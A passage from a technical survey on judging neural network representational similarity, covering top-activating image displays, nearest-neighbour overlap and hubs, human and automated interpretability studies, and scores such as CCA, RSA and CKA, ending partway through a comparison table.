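The rank correlation uses the images' ranks, which run from 1 to 1,000 and have a mean of 500.5. The nine shared images have ranks 992 to 1,000 for both units, on average 495.5 above the mean, so they contribute about 9 × 495.5² ≈ 2.21 million to the sum of products. The other 991 have an average rank of 496, or 4.5 below the mean, and contribute about 991 × 4.5² ≈ 0.02 million on average. Perfect agreement would give 83.3 million, so the expected correlation is 2.23 / 83.3, or about 0.03. Two unrelated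 units would often have a correlation that high on 1,000 images, because chance typically moves it by about 0.03 in either direction.

Two unrelated units would share an average of only 0.08 images in their top nine, so the units with matching displays have something in common. But the displays show this for only nine images, and a viewer would naturally assume that the units respond similarly to the rest.

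Ordinary correlation can also be misleading here. If the nine shared images all have an activation of 10 and the others are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the correlation is about 0.91, because a few large values dominate it.

Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025) encountered this problem while comparing networks in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*. They describe each network's layer in terms of visual concepts, which are patterns of activation, and give every image patch a value for how strongly it shows each concept. They then use a weighted sum of one network's activations to predict the values of a concept found in the other. They observe that two dissimilar concepts may share their top images while their values on all the other images are entirely uncorrelated. The section on studies that compare pictures with measured similarity describes their method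 and results.

They choose the weights to minimise the average squared error, which makes this more likely. Predicting 5 for a patch whose real value is 10 adds 25 to the total squared error. Predicting 0.25 for a patch whose real value is 0.5 is wrong by the same proportion but adds only 0.0625, so it would take 400 such errors to equal the single large one. The fit therefore reduces errors on the largest values even when this makes it less accurate on the rest, and the display shows the patches with the largest values.

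The case of 1,000 images is artificial, but the same three researchers found a similar case in a trained network. In *Representational Difference Explanations*, Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025) trained a small network to recognise handwritten 3s, 5s and 8s. They compared its representation after one pass through the training data, when it was 94% accurate, with its representation after five, when it was 98% accurate. They extracted three concepts from each representation and displayed the images with the highest values for each concept. The two sets of displays were effectively the same. The representations differed in the smaller, noisier values for digits that the earlier version was less certain about, and those digits were never among the images displayed. This one small example shows that the problem can occur in practice, but not how common it is.

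### Showing the disagreements

For concepts with low similarity, the 2025 paper on visual concepts proposes a different display. It still shows the top patches for the real concept, but next to them it shows the patches whose values the other network most over-predicts and most under-predicts. Here is a made-up example for a concept that responds to a blue jay's tail:

| Patch | Real value | Predicted value | Predicted minus real |
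|---|---|---|---|
| Tail, close up | 9.0 | 8.8 | −0.2 |
| Tail, in flight | 8.5 | 8.6 | +0.1 |
| Tail, in shade | 4.0 | 0.5 | −3.5 |
| Blue flowerpot | 0.5 | 4.5 | +4.0 |
| Bare branch | 0.2 | 0.3 | +0.1 |

Both columns of values would give the same display of the top two patches. The new display would show the flowerpot as over-predicted and the shaded tail as under-predicted, which suggests that the other network confuses the tail with other blue things and fails to detect it in poor light. Kondapaneni and colleagues show at most one patch per image for variety, and exclude the concept's top ten images from the over- and under-predicted sets.

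The new display is a clear improvement, but it also shows extremes. Unless the prediction is perfect, some patches will have the largest errors, even if the two concepts are nearly identical. The display can show how two concepts differ, but the viewer still needs the correlation to know how large the difference is.

### Counting shared neighbours

A neighbour display can also lead to a number. Instead of judging whether two layers retrieve similar-looking images, a researcher can count how often they retrieve the same ones. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, used such a score, a variant of earlier measures, to compare 78 vision models. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, define it as follows. For each of n images, let N_X(i) be the set of the k images nearest to image i in layer X, and N_Y(i) the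 same for layer Y. The mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap is

(1/n) Σᵢ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k,

which is the average share of neighbours the two layers have in common. It ranges from 0 to 1.

Suppose layers X and Y each have one unit, with the activations below, and k = 2. The layers differ only in that the activations for the dog and the fox are swapped.

| Photograph | X | Y | Neighbours in X | Neighbours in Y | Share in common |
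|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitten | 0 | 0 | cat, dog | cat, fox | 0.5 |
| Cat | 1 | 1 | kitten, dog | kitten, fox | 0.5 |
| Dog | 3 | 7 | cat, kitten | fox, car | 0 |
| Fox | 7 | 3 | dog, car | cat, kitten | 0 |
| Car | 12 | 12 | fox, dog | dog, fox | 1 |

The overlap is (0.5 + 0.5 + 0 + 0 + 1) / 5 = 0.4, which is less than two unrelated layers would have on average. If the layers are unrelated, each neighbour in X has a probability of k/(n − 1) of also being a neighbour in Y, because k of the n − 1 other images are neighbours in Y. The expected overlap is therefore k/(n − 1), which is 2/4 = 0.5 here. Gröger and colleagues prove that this holds for layers of any width, provided there are no ties. This is an advantage over scores such as CKA, whose chance level rises with the number of units.

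The overlap expected by chance is much lower in larger pools. With k = 10 and n = 1,024, it is about 0.01. Koepke and colleagues compared DINOv2's neighbours for 1,024 Wikipedia images with a language model's neighbours for their captions, and found an overlap of 0.135. This is about 14 times the chance level, but the models still share only 1.35 of every ten neighbours on average.

The score also depends on how large k is relative to n. When Koepke and colleagues kept the queries and k = 10 but enlarged the pool to 15 million images, the overlap fell to 0.008. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Plato to Aristotle* why such a drop need not mean that the models agree less than they seemed to. The tenth-nearest image marks a boundary around the query, and the overlap falls when an image is inside the boundary in one model but outside it in the other. Adding images to the pool moves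 the boundary inwards. Ten neighbours are the nearest 1% of 1,000 images but the nearest 0.001% of a million, so the same k tests much finer agreement in a larger pool.

Koepke and colleagues agree that a fixed k becomes a finer test as the pool grows, and found that the overlap stayed stable when k was always 1% of the pool. An overlap score is therefore hard to interpret without both k and the pool size, n. They also found that pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger pools, so the finer test doesn't force every score towards zero. The image and language models seem to represent broad categories similarly but details differently. For example, given a photograph of a car, the vision model may retrieve a car in the same pose, while the language model retrieves a caption about the same make of car in any pose.

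### Crowded distances and hubs

Nearest neighbours are less informative if all the other images are almost as near. *Down with the Hierarchy* (2024), a paper on fast neighbour search, notes that Euclidean distance becomes less useful for distinguishing points as the number of dimensions grows, an effect called distance concentration. For random points with d independent standard normal coordinates, the squared distance between two points averages 2d, with a standard deviation of 2√(2d). The ratio of the standard deviation to the average is therefore √(2/d), which is 100% for 2 coordinates and about 3% for 2,000.

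The activations in a trained layer are far from independent, so the effect is usually weaker than this. Still, in Koepke and colleagues' pool of a million images, the average cosine similarity between a query and its neighbours in DINOv2 was 0.906 at k = 1 and 0.888 at k = 10. With differences that small, a minor change to the layer could reorder the neighbours. Printing the distance under each photograph, along with the typical distance between two random images, would help readers judge whether the order is meaningful.

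High-dimensional layers can also have hubs, which are images that appear among the neighbours of a great many others. In *GICDM*, Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2026) measure this by counting how many times each image appears in the other images' lists of k neighbours. The average count is always k, but a few images may have very high counts while many appear in no list at all. In a display of queries and their neighbours, a hub appears in many rows, even beside unrelated queries.

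Random normally distributed points again show how this happens. In high dimensions, two such points x and y are almost perpendicular as seen from the origin, so by Pythagoras ‖x − y‖² ≈ ‖x‖² + ‖y‖². The nearest y to a query x is therefore roughly the one closest to the origin, so almost every query has the same nearest neighbour. More generally, hubs arise because neighbours tend to lie in the direction where points are denser. Salvy and colleagues stress that collecting more images doesn't solve this.

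Scaling rows to length 1 can help, since it removes differences in distance from the origin. *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces* (2023) tried this on three simulated normal datasets. In the worst affected dataset, the skewness of the counts (how lopsided they are) fell from 11.62 to 0.37. But Salvy and colleagues found that scaling does not eliminate hubs in other kinds of data.

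Another remedy is to divide the distance between two images by √(μ₁μ₂), where μ₁ and μ₂ are each image's average distance to its own nearest neighbours. Suppose a query is 4 away from a hub with μ = 2, and 5 away from an ordinary image with μ = 5. The query's own μ divides both distances by the same factor, so we can ignore it. The rescaled distances are 4/√2 ≈ 2.8 and 5/√5 ≈ 2.2, so the ordinary image is now nearer.

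It isn't clear how often researchers need to worry about hubs. Salvy and colleagues found them in modern embedding spaces used to evaluate image generators. *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (2023) found generally low levels of hubness in every domain it examined, and made no correction for it. Researchers can easily check their own layer and pool by counting how often each image appears among the nearest neighbours of the others.

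Hubs can raise the overlap score when two layers share them. If the same five images are among the ten nearest neighbours of almost every image in both layers, the overlap will be around 0.5 even if the layers agree about nothing else. This is a real similarity between the layers, though probably not the one a reader has in mind. Hubs don't change the average overlap of random representations, which Gröger and colleagues prove is k/(n − 1) at any width. Their passing remark that distance concentration inflates this overlap is hard to reconcile with that proof.

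### What neighbours show well

Nearest neighbours are good evidence about local structure, meaning which real images a layer treats as nearly the same. If a dog's neighbours are dogs in other poses and against other backgrounds, pose and background have little effect on the layer's activations, at least for that dog. Rotating a layer's activations, as in the example of layer P, changes the pictures of individual units but not the neighbours.

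Nearest-neighbour overlap is much less informative about how a layer arranges images that are far apart. For example, two layers might both sort 30 photographs into tight groups of ten dogs, ten cats and ten cars. With k = 9, each photograph's nearest neighbours are the other nine in its group, so the overlap between the layers is exactly 1. Yet the dogs could be closer to the cats in one layer and closer to the cars in the other.

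Looking at the neighbours can also explain a score. Koepke and colleagues inspected the few matches between the image and language models that remained in their largest pools. Most were near-duplicates that their filtering had missed, such as the same picture cropped a few pixels differently, and the overlap score counted them like any other match.

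## How people and image models judge visual similarity

A researcher who decides that two units match by looking at their top-activating photographs is relying on their own judgement of visual similarity. In 2020 researchers began to test how well people interpret such pictures, and others later tried replacing the people with image-similarity models. The experiments bear on three claims that are easy to confuse: that viewers agree with one another, that viewers can predict a unit's strongest responses, and that viewers can tell whether two representations are similar. Comparing networks by eye depends on the last claim, but nearly all the evidence is about prediction.

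### Predicting which photograph activates a unit more

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) introduced the basic experiment in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. On each trial, a viewer saw reference images that strongly activate one channel of InceptionV1, next to others that activate it least. Between them were two new photographs, one from each end of the channel's range of activations on ImageNet. The viewer had to pick the one that activated the channel more, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

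The ten people in the first experiment were right 82% of the time with optimised images as references, 92% with photographs, and close to 50% with no references. They were also more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Borowski and colleagues found the advantage of photographs significant using a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether the same people's scores shift consistently from one condition to another.

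A second experiment with 23 people varied the number of references. With a single strongly activating image, viewers scored 64% if it was optimised and 73% if it was a photograph. With nine strong and nine weak references, they scored 72% with optimised images and 91% with photographs. The 72% is ten points lower than in the first experiment, so the exact size of the gap between optimised images and photographs is uncertain. People who knew about convolutional networks did no better than people who didn't (p = 0.44), but a test this small could easily miss a modest difference.

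Photographs had an advantage because the questions were also about photographs. Borowski and colleagues reasonably reply that people mostly want to know how units behave on natural inputs. They also made the task as easy as they could, to estimate an upper bound on how helpful the pictures are. Even so, they write that they were often surprised when a viewer picked the right image, and could not say how the viewer had done it.

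### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

Someone can tell two very different photographs apart without knowing which parts matter to the unit. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues set a task that depends on this knowledge in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit of InceptionV1 and made two copies, each with a plain square over a different place. The square reduced the activation as much as possible in one copy and as little as possible in the other. Viewers had to pick the copy with the higher activation.

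Fifty crowd workers and the paper's two first authors completed each of five conditions. In the "blurred" condition, the references were photographs blurred except for the most important patch.

| Reference images | Accuracy, crowd workers | Accuracy, two authors | Agreement between crowd workers (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised | 67% | 69% | 0.14 |
| Photographs | 67% | 73% | 0.33 |
| Both kinds | 67% | 68% | 0.29 |
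| Blurred photographs | 66% | 70% | 0.24 |
| None | 60% | 62% | 0.28 |

In a Mann–Whitney U test, which compares separate groups of people by ranking their scores, only the condition without references differed from the others. The reference pictures therefore helped, but by only six or seven percentage points. Two rules that ignore the unit did nearly as well, each being right about 63% of the time. One always picks the copy that leaves the main object visible, and the other always picks the copy whose square covers the more uniform area.

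The last column shows Cohen's kappa, which measures how often two viewers give the same answer, beyond chance. The formula is κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed share of matching answers and pₑ is the share expected by chance. If both viewers pick each copy half the time, pₑ is 0.5. A κ of 0.33 then means the viewers give the same answer on about 67% of trials, and a κ of 0.14 means about 57%.

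In this experiment, people who saw photographs and people who saw optimised images were equally accurate, but those who saw photographs agreed with one another much more. People who saw no references agreed about twice as much as people who saw optimised images, even though they had no information about the unit. Their agreement must have come from the photographs in the question and from shared habits, such as wanting to keep the main object in view. Agreement among five colleagues about what a unit responds to is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

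### Nine models and harder questions

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel used the original task again to test whether larger models are easier to interpret. They collected more than 130,000 answers about 767 units in nine models, and 76,000 of those answers passed their quality checks. The models ranged from GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million.

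With photographs as references, viewers scored around 80% on all nine models. Most pairs of models did not differ significantly in a Conover test adjusted for the number of comparisons. Viewers scored lower on the most recent designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, than on GoogLeNet, which was then almost a decade old. Photographs again helped viewers more than optimised images did.

The team also ran a harder version of the task on two of the models, and its results matter more for anyone who judges similarity by eye. The references were the same, but the photographs in the question had less extreme activations. Accuracy fell sharply even when these photographs came from the 99th percentile, where a photograph still activates the unit more than 99% of photographs do. With optimised references, accuracy fell close to chance on the harder questions. The units that were easiest to interpret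 when the photographs had extreme activations were not reliably the easiest in the harder version.

The team found that the distribution of activations has a single peak and a smooth tail. This is evidence against the idea that a unit's very strongest responses come from a separate kind of image, which would make the harder questions unfair. A viewer who scores 80% or 90% on the easy task has learned something about the unit's strongest responses, but not much about the rest of its range.

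Some of that 80% also comes from elimination. If the weakly activating references show corn and so does one of the two photographs in the question, a viewer can pick the other one without knowing what the unit responds to. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated the easy task for two of the nine models, but replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the unit's ranking (25,000th out of 50,000), which carry almost no information about what activates the unit. Viewers were still right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, both above chance in a binomial test.

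The 2023 scores were 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. ResNet-50 scored 23 points above its baseline and ViT-B/32 about 26 points above its own, so subtracting the baselines reverses their order. This subtraction assumes that the effects of elimination and recognition add together, which may not be true. The reversal is a good reason to ignore three-point differences between models, but it doesn't establish that the transformer is easier to interpret.

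### Replacing the viewer with a similarity model

Having people test all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost around $25,000, according to a 2023 estimate. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) ran the same trials with LPIPS instead of people. LPIPS measures the similarity of two images by comparing their activations in several layers of an image classifier such as AlexNet. Their program picked the photograph that was closest to any of the nine strongly activating references. It matched people's choices moderately well for early layers of ResNet-50, with an AUC of up to 0.71 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), but did worse for later layers.

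Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, built their Machine Interpretability Score (MIS) on a newer similarity model, DreamSim. DreamSim runs two images through several vision networks and computes the cosine similarity of the resulting activations. Its developers fine-tuned those networks to match people's judgements of how alike pairs of images are. The score for a unit works as follows:

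1. Take a trial from the human task, with nine strongly activating references (E⁺), nine weakly activating ones (E⁻), a strongly activating query q⁺ and a weakly activating query q⁻.
2. Compute the DreamSim similarity between each query and each reference, and average it over each set of nine to get s(q, E).
3. For each query, compute Δ(q) = s(q, E⁺) − s(q, E⁻), which is high if the query looks more like the strong references than the weak ones.
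4. Turn the difference between the queries into a probability of answering correctly, p = σ(α[Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)]), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).
5. Average p over 20 trials.

The constant α controls how confident the answers are. It is the only number the team fitted to human data, and they fitted it using 5% of the units with human scores.

Suppose the strong query has an average similarity of 0.60 to the strong references and 0.35 to the weak ones, and the weak query has 0.40 and 0.45. Then Δ is 0.25 for the strong query and −0.05 for the weak one, a difference of 0.30. The paper gives α = 0.16. Multiplying the difference by α would give p = 0.51. With cosine similarities, p could then never exceed 0.66, but the reported scores reach 0.99, so the team probably divided by α, which gives p = 0.87.

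The score reproduces the 2023 results well. Its correlation with the human scores was 0.98 across the nine models, some of which people had judged under several conditions, and 0.80 across individual units. Each human score averages only about 30 answers, so another 30 people would have produced somewhat different scores. The team estimated that this noise alone limits the correlation across units to about 0.82.

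Zimmermann and colleagues also made predictions before collecting new answers. They picked the units with the highest and lowest MIS in GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, leaving out those that people had already judged, and tested 236 participants on them. Participants did best on the high-scoring units, worst on the low-scoring ones, and in between on randomly chosen units.

The choice of similarity model matters a great deal for individual units, but hardly at all for averages over whole models:

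| Similarity model | Networks it uses | Correlation with people, whole models | Correlation with people, single units |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | Several newer networks, fine-tuned on human judgements | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| DISTS | VGG16 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| LPIPS | AlexNet | 0.98 | about 0.5 |

Averaging over dozens of units cancels most of the errors on individual units. A near-perfect correlation across models is therefore weak evidence that a similarity model can judge a single set of pictures, which is what someone needs it for when comparing two units.

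### When one network judges another

DreamSim scores how alike two photographs look by taking the cosine between their activations in its own networks, so the score is itself a measured similarity. This makes it risky to use DreamSim to test whether visual similarity follows measured similarity. Suppose a unit in the network under study responds to a texture that people don't notice, and DreamSim's networks also respond to it. DreamSim would rate the unit's top-activating images as alike, even though a person would see nothing in common. The score would then reflect the resemblance between the two networks instead of anything people see in the images.

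The risk is greatest when the judge and the network had similar training. For example, DreamSim builds on networks trained with methods such as CLIP's, and two of the nine models from 2023 were CLIP models. Fine-tuning on human judgements should reduce the problem, and the strong correlation with human answers suggests that it isn't severe for those nine models. Researchers can test for it by repeating the comparison with a differently trained judge and by asking people about a random sample of the pictures.

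The automated score also rewards elimination, as the human task does. The expression inside the brackets in step 4 can be rearranged as

[s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁺)] + [s(q⁻, E⁻) − s(q⁺, E⁻)],

where the first difference uses only the strong references and the second only the weak ones. In the example these are 0.20 and 0.10. If the strong references were completely uninformative, the first would be zero, and the second alone would still give p = 0.65.

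A ResNet-50 with random weights already had an average MIS well above chance. The score rose steeply in the first pass through the training data, to about 0.93, then slowly declined as the network became more accurate. The above-chance start isn't necessarily a fault, because random filters can respond to colour or contrast, and images with the same colours do look alike. But it means that top images that look alike are not evidence that the network has learned a concept, and an untrained network's score is a better baseline than 50%.

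Automation let the team score far more units than before, over 70 million in 835 models. The models' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91. Models that classified ImageNet images more accurately tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5.

### Vision transformers and human similarity judgements

The 2026 study by Colin and colleagues returned to human viewers but dropped the earlier task of choosing between two photographs. It covers six vision transformers. ViT-S and ViT-B were trained on labelled images, while DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP are widely used general-purpose models. To avoid polysemantic units, the team tested directions found by sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few out of thousands of directions. Each direction, or "feature", is supposed to represent one concept.

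Viewers saw a MACO image of a feature, nine top-activating photographs, and heatmaps showing where the feature was active in them. Some then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. Others described the feature in a few words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

The score for a click depends on p, the share of the heatmap's pixels with lower values than the clicked pixel, and m, the share with values below the heatmap's mean. A click below the mean scores 0.5p/m, and a click above it scores 0.5 + 0.5(p − m)/(1 − m). If m = 0.7, for example, a click with p = 0.85 scores 0.75. Colin and colleagues treat 0.5 as chance, but clicks at random places would average 0.75 − 0.5m, which is 0.40 in this example. The true chance level is therefore lower for features whose activation is concentrated in a small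 area. People also tend to click on the main object rather than at random, so asking some of them to click without seeing the explanation would give a better baseline.

The table gives each model's median click score as a percentage, the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature (as judged by a language model), and those people's average confidence.

| Model | Click score | Similarity of descriptions | Confidence |
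|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B did better than the four general-purpose models on both tasks. Viewers were more confident about DINOv2's features than about any other model's, yet they did worst at locating them and agreed least about what they were, so their confidence was a poor guide to how well they had understood the pictures.

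The team also checked whether a model's features are easier to read if the model judges similarity as people do. Agreement with people's fine-grained judgements, which compare things within a category, such as two species of butterfly, did not predict the click scores (correlations of −0.41 and 0.20 on two datasets). For coarse-grained judgements, which compare broad categories, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass, the correlations were 0.84 (p = 0.036) and 0.71 (p = 0.110). The results for people's descriptions were similar.

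These correlations are suggestive at best because they cover only six models. The team ran 15 tests, comparing each of three measures of readability with each of five measures of agreement with people. The smallest p-value was 0.03, and a standard correction for 15 tests would require one below about 0.003. The team found no correlation for fine-grained judgements, but six models are too few to rule out a moderate one. Agreement on these judgements may also have varied too little between models to explain differences in readability. Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026), in *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, describe it as uniformly high.

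Readability correlated even more strongly with how concentrated a model's features were within the image (0.91 for the click scores). Colin and colleagues acknowledge that concentration and coarse-grained agreement may be correlated, in which case six models are too few to separate them. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues looked for a similar effect in single units and found no reliable relationship.

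### Can viewers tell whether two representations are similar?

None of these experiments asked viewers to compare two representations. Borowski and colleagues say that their task can't show how helpful the pictures are for comparing networks. The later studies do compare models, but only by how readable each model's units or features are. Two models could both score 80% without having a single unit in common.

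Someone who can predict a unit's activations well may still be poor at comparing units. The two units described earlier had the same nine top-activating photographs but unrelated activations on the other 991. If the strongly activating photographs in the questions came from those nine, a viewer could do very well on both units and then wrongly conclude that they respond to the same things.

A direct test would show viewers pictures from many pairs of units and ask how alike the two sets in each pair look. The experimenter would then check whether these ratings follow the correlation between the two units' activations over a large set of images. The pairs would have to include some whose pictures look alike although their activations don't match, and some with the opposite pattern. Otherwise, viewers could do well without being tested on the difficult cases.

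Researchers could replace the viewers with DreamSim, for example by averaging the similarity between every top-activating image of one unit and every top-activating image of the other. They would need a separate experiment to test whether DreamSim agrees with people about how alike two whole sets look, because its developers fitted it to judgements about pairs of images and the MIS team tested it on matching a single photograph to a set.

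## Scores of representational similarity

Correlation is enough to compare two units because each unit is a single column of activations. Two layers have many columns each, with no given correspondence between them, so researchers have devised several scores for comparing layers. These scores can disagree because each is unaffected by different changes to a layer, and so implies a different meaning of "the same representation".

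In the formulas below, X and Y are the activation matrices of two layers for the same n images, with each unit's mean subtracted. ‖X‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of X. XᵀY has one entry for each pair of units, one from each layer, equal to the sum over images of the product of their activations.

### Matching units one to one

The strictest approach looks for a counterpart for every unit. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four networks based on AlexNet from different random starting weights. They correlated every unit in a layer of one network with every unit in the same layer of another, using the ImageNet validation photographs, and then paired the units so that the sum of the correlations was as large as possible. The score is the average correlation of the pairs,

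(1/p) Σⱼ r(xⱼ, y_π(j)),

where p is the number of units and π(j) is the partner of unit j.

Pairing units one-to-one can make networks look less alike than they are. Li and colleagues point out that one network might use six units for human faces and another only five, which would leave the sixth with an almost unrelated partner. They therefore also let several units share a partner. Even then, the correlations in the first layer ranged from nearly 1 down to about 0.3, so some units had close counterparts in the other network and others did not. The result hardly depended on the choice of measure, since seven of the eight best pairs in that layer stayed the same when correlation was replaced with mutual information, which also detects nonlinear relations.

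Reordering the units or multiplying a unit's activations by a positive constant doesn't change this score, but rotating the layer does. Two layers count as the same only if every unit has a perfectly correlated partner. These partners also have the same top-activating images, so this score is the closest to comparing layers by looking at pictures of their units.

### Rotating one layer onto the other

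Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, treat matching as one member of a family. The researcher chooses a set of allowed changes T and measures the difference that remains after the best one:

d(X, Y) = min_T ‖X − YT‖.

If T can only reorder the units, this is one-to-one matching with distances in place of correlations. If T can be any rotation or reflection, d is the Procrustes distance. We rotate or reflect one cloud of images to fit the other as closely as possible, then measure the remaining gaps. If one layer has fewer units, we can add columns of zeros to make up the difference.

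The Procrustes distance is zero exactly when every pair of images is equally far apart in both layers. Doubling all the activations in one layer changes the distance, so researchers often first scale both layers so that ‖X‖ = ‖Y‖ = 1. The distance then ranges from 0 to √2.

An advantage of this family is that its distances satisfy the triangle inequality, so the distance from A to C is never more than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. Williams and colleagues note that the usual scores based on canonical correlation, representational similarity analysis and CKA can violate it. This matters when sorting hundreds of networks into groups, because two networks could be grouped together because both are close to a third, even though they are far from each other.

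### Canonical correlation

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) allows more changes than rotation. It looks for a weighted sum of X's units and a weighted sum of Y's units that correlate as strongly as possible:

ρ₁ = max corr(Xw, Yv), over all weights w and v.

Canonical correlation analysis then finds a second pair of weighted sums, with correlation ρ₂, each uncorrelated with the earlier sum from its own layer. It continues until the smaller layer has no directions left. The usual score is the average, (1/p) Σᵢ ρᵢ, where p is the number of units in the smaller layer. This score measures how much of the information that weighted sums can extract from one layer can also be extracted from the other.

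The CCA score is unchanged by any invertible linear map, which can rotate, stretch and skew the cloud of images in any way that another linear map could undo. CCA therefore treats two layers of equal width as the same if such a map (plus a constant) converts one into the other. One argument for this definition is that the next layer of a network starts by computing weighted sums, so it could undo the map and produce the same output.

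Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, trained two small networks on the same task from different starting points and plotted the activations of the most active neurons over the dataset. These plots looked very different between the networks, but plots of the top pairs of directions their method found were nearly identical, apart from their sign. Some resemblance was guaranteed, since the method picks directions for their high correlation, but the example does show that differences between individual neurons can hide a strong similarity between layers.

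Their method, singular vector CCA (SVCCA), has three steps:

1. In each layer, find the directions along which the activations vary most, and keep enough of them to account for 99% of the variance.
2. Run CCA on the directions that remain.
3. Average the correlations.

The first step of SVCCA keeps the directions that account for 99% of the variance and removes the weaker ones, which Raghu and colleagues regard as mostly noise. When one layer of 512 units was restricted to the 25 directions that SVCCA ranked highest, the network classified images almost as accurately as it did with the whole layer. Reaching similar accuracy with single neurons, chosen at random or for their high activation, required many more than 25. Rotating a representation never changes its SVCCA score, but other invertible linear maps can, because they can change which directions the first step keeps.

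Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, object to giving all directions equal weight in the average. They found that many directions kept changing long after a network's performance had settled, while those that had stabilised early stayed stable. An average over all of them therefore tends to underestimate similarity. Their projection-weighted version, PWCCA, is

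Σᵢ αᵢρᵢ / Σᵢ αᵢ, with αᵢ = Σⱼ |hᵢ · xⱼ|,

where hᵢ is the i-th weighted sum from layer X, scaled to length 1, and xⱼ is the column for unit j. A direction gets a large weight if it accounts for much of X's activations. In a simulation with a known amount of shared structure, adding noise dimensions lowered the plain average sharply but hardly affected PWCCA.

PWCCA computes its weights only from X, so swapping the layers can change the score. Rotating X changes the weights, but applying any invertible linear map to Y doesn't change the score. Each weight is a sum over units, so the order of the units can't affect the score, although Klabunde and colleagues list PWCCA as sensitive to it.

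Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) prove in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that a score unchanged by every invertible linear map cannot distinguish between layers that have at least as many independent units as there are images. With 500 photographs and two layers of 512 units, for example, CCA can generally find weighted sums of the units that agree perfectly on all 500, whatever the layers respond to. They also argue that stretching matters in real networks, because stretching a layer changes how training proceeds, and because networks with different starting points develop similar directions of large variance. CCA gives these directions no more weight than directions of small variance.

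### Comparing the relations between images

Neuroscientists face the same problem when they compare a brain region with a computer model, since neurons have no obvious partners among the model's units. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) avoids it by comparing relations between images. A researcher computes how dissimilar every two images are within each layer, which gives two tables with one row and one column per image. The score is the correlation between the two tables, often a rank correlation:

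RSA = r(D_X, D_Y), taken over all pairs of different images.

*Representational geometry* (2013) stresses that comparing tables of dissimilarities between stimuli removes the need to pair units or brain measurements. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (2014) describes the same kind of table for stimuli in general, with zeros along the diagonal because each stimulus is identical to itself. *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation* (2014) uses 96 images, so each table holds 4,560 different pairs.

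Whether rotating or scaling a layer changes its RSA score depends on the measure of dissimilarity. With Euclidean distance and rank correlation, neither rotating a layer nor scaling it as a whole changes the score, and two layers get the highest score if they rank the pairs of images in the same order from closest to farthest. The 2014 study used 1 minus the correlation between two images' rows of activations. This measure subtracts each image's average activation across units, which rotation can change, so rotating a layer can change the score.

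CKA also compares relations between images. Its linear version is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

The numerator sums the squared products for every pair of units. Kornblith and colleagues show that it also equals Σᵢⱼ (xᵢ · xⱼ)(yᵢ · yⱼ), where xᵢ and yᵢ are now the rows for image i. CKA is therefore high when pairs of images that lie in the same direction from the average image in one layer also do so in the other. The denominator keeps the score between 0 and 1.

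Rotating a layer, reordering its units or scaling all of it by the same factor does not change linear CKA, but stretching it in one direction does. A score of 1 means that the distances between images are the same in both layers, up to a common scale. CKA weights each direction in proportion to its variance, so a few high-variance directions can largely determine the score.

### Six scores for three changes

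The four photographs described earlier illustrate these differences. Layer P has a dog-face unit and a vehicle unit, and layer Q has the same dog-face unit and a unit for red. The table compares P with Q, with a copy of P rotated by 45 degrees, and with a copy of P in which the vehicle unit's activations are ten times as large. Here, RSA uses Euclidean distance and rank correlation, and the Procrustes distance uses layers scaled to length 1.

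| Score | P and Q | P and rotated P | P and stretched P |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one matching | 0.50 | 0.57 | 1 |
| Procrustes distance (0 = same) | 0.57 | 0 | 0.61 |
| Mean canonical correlation | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| PWCCA | 0.85 | 1 | 1 |
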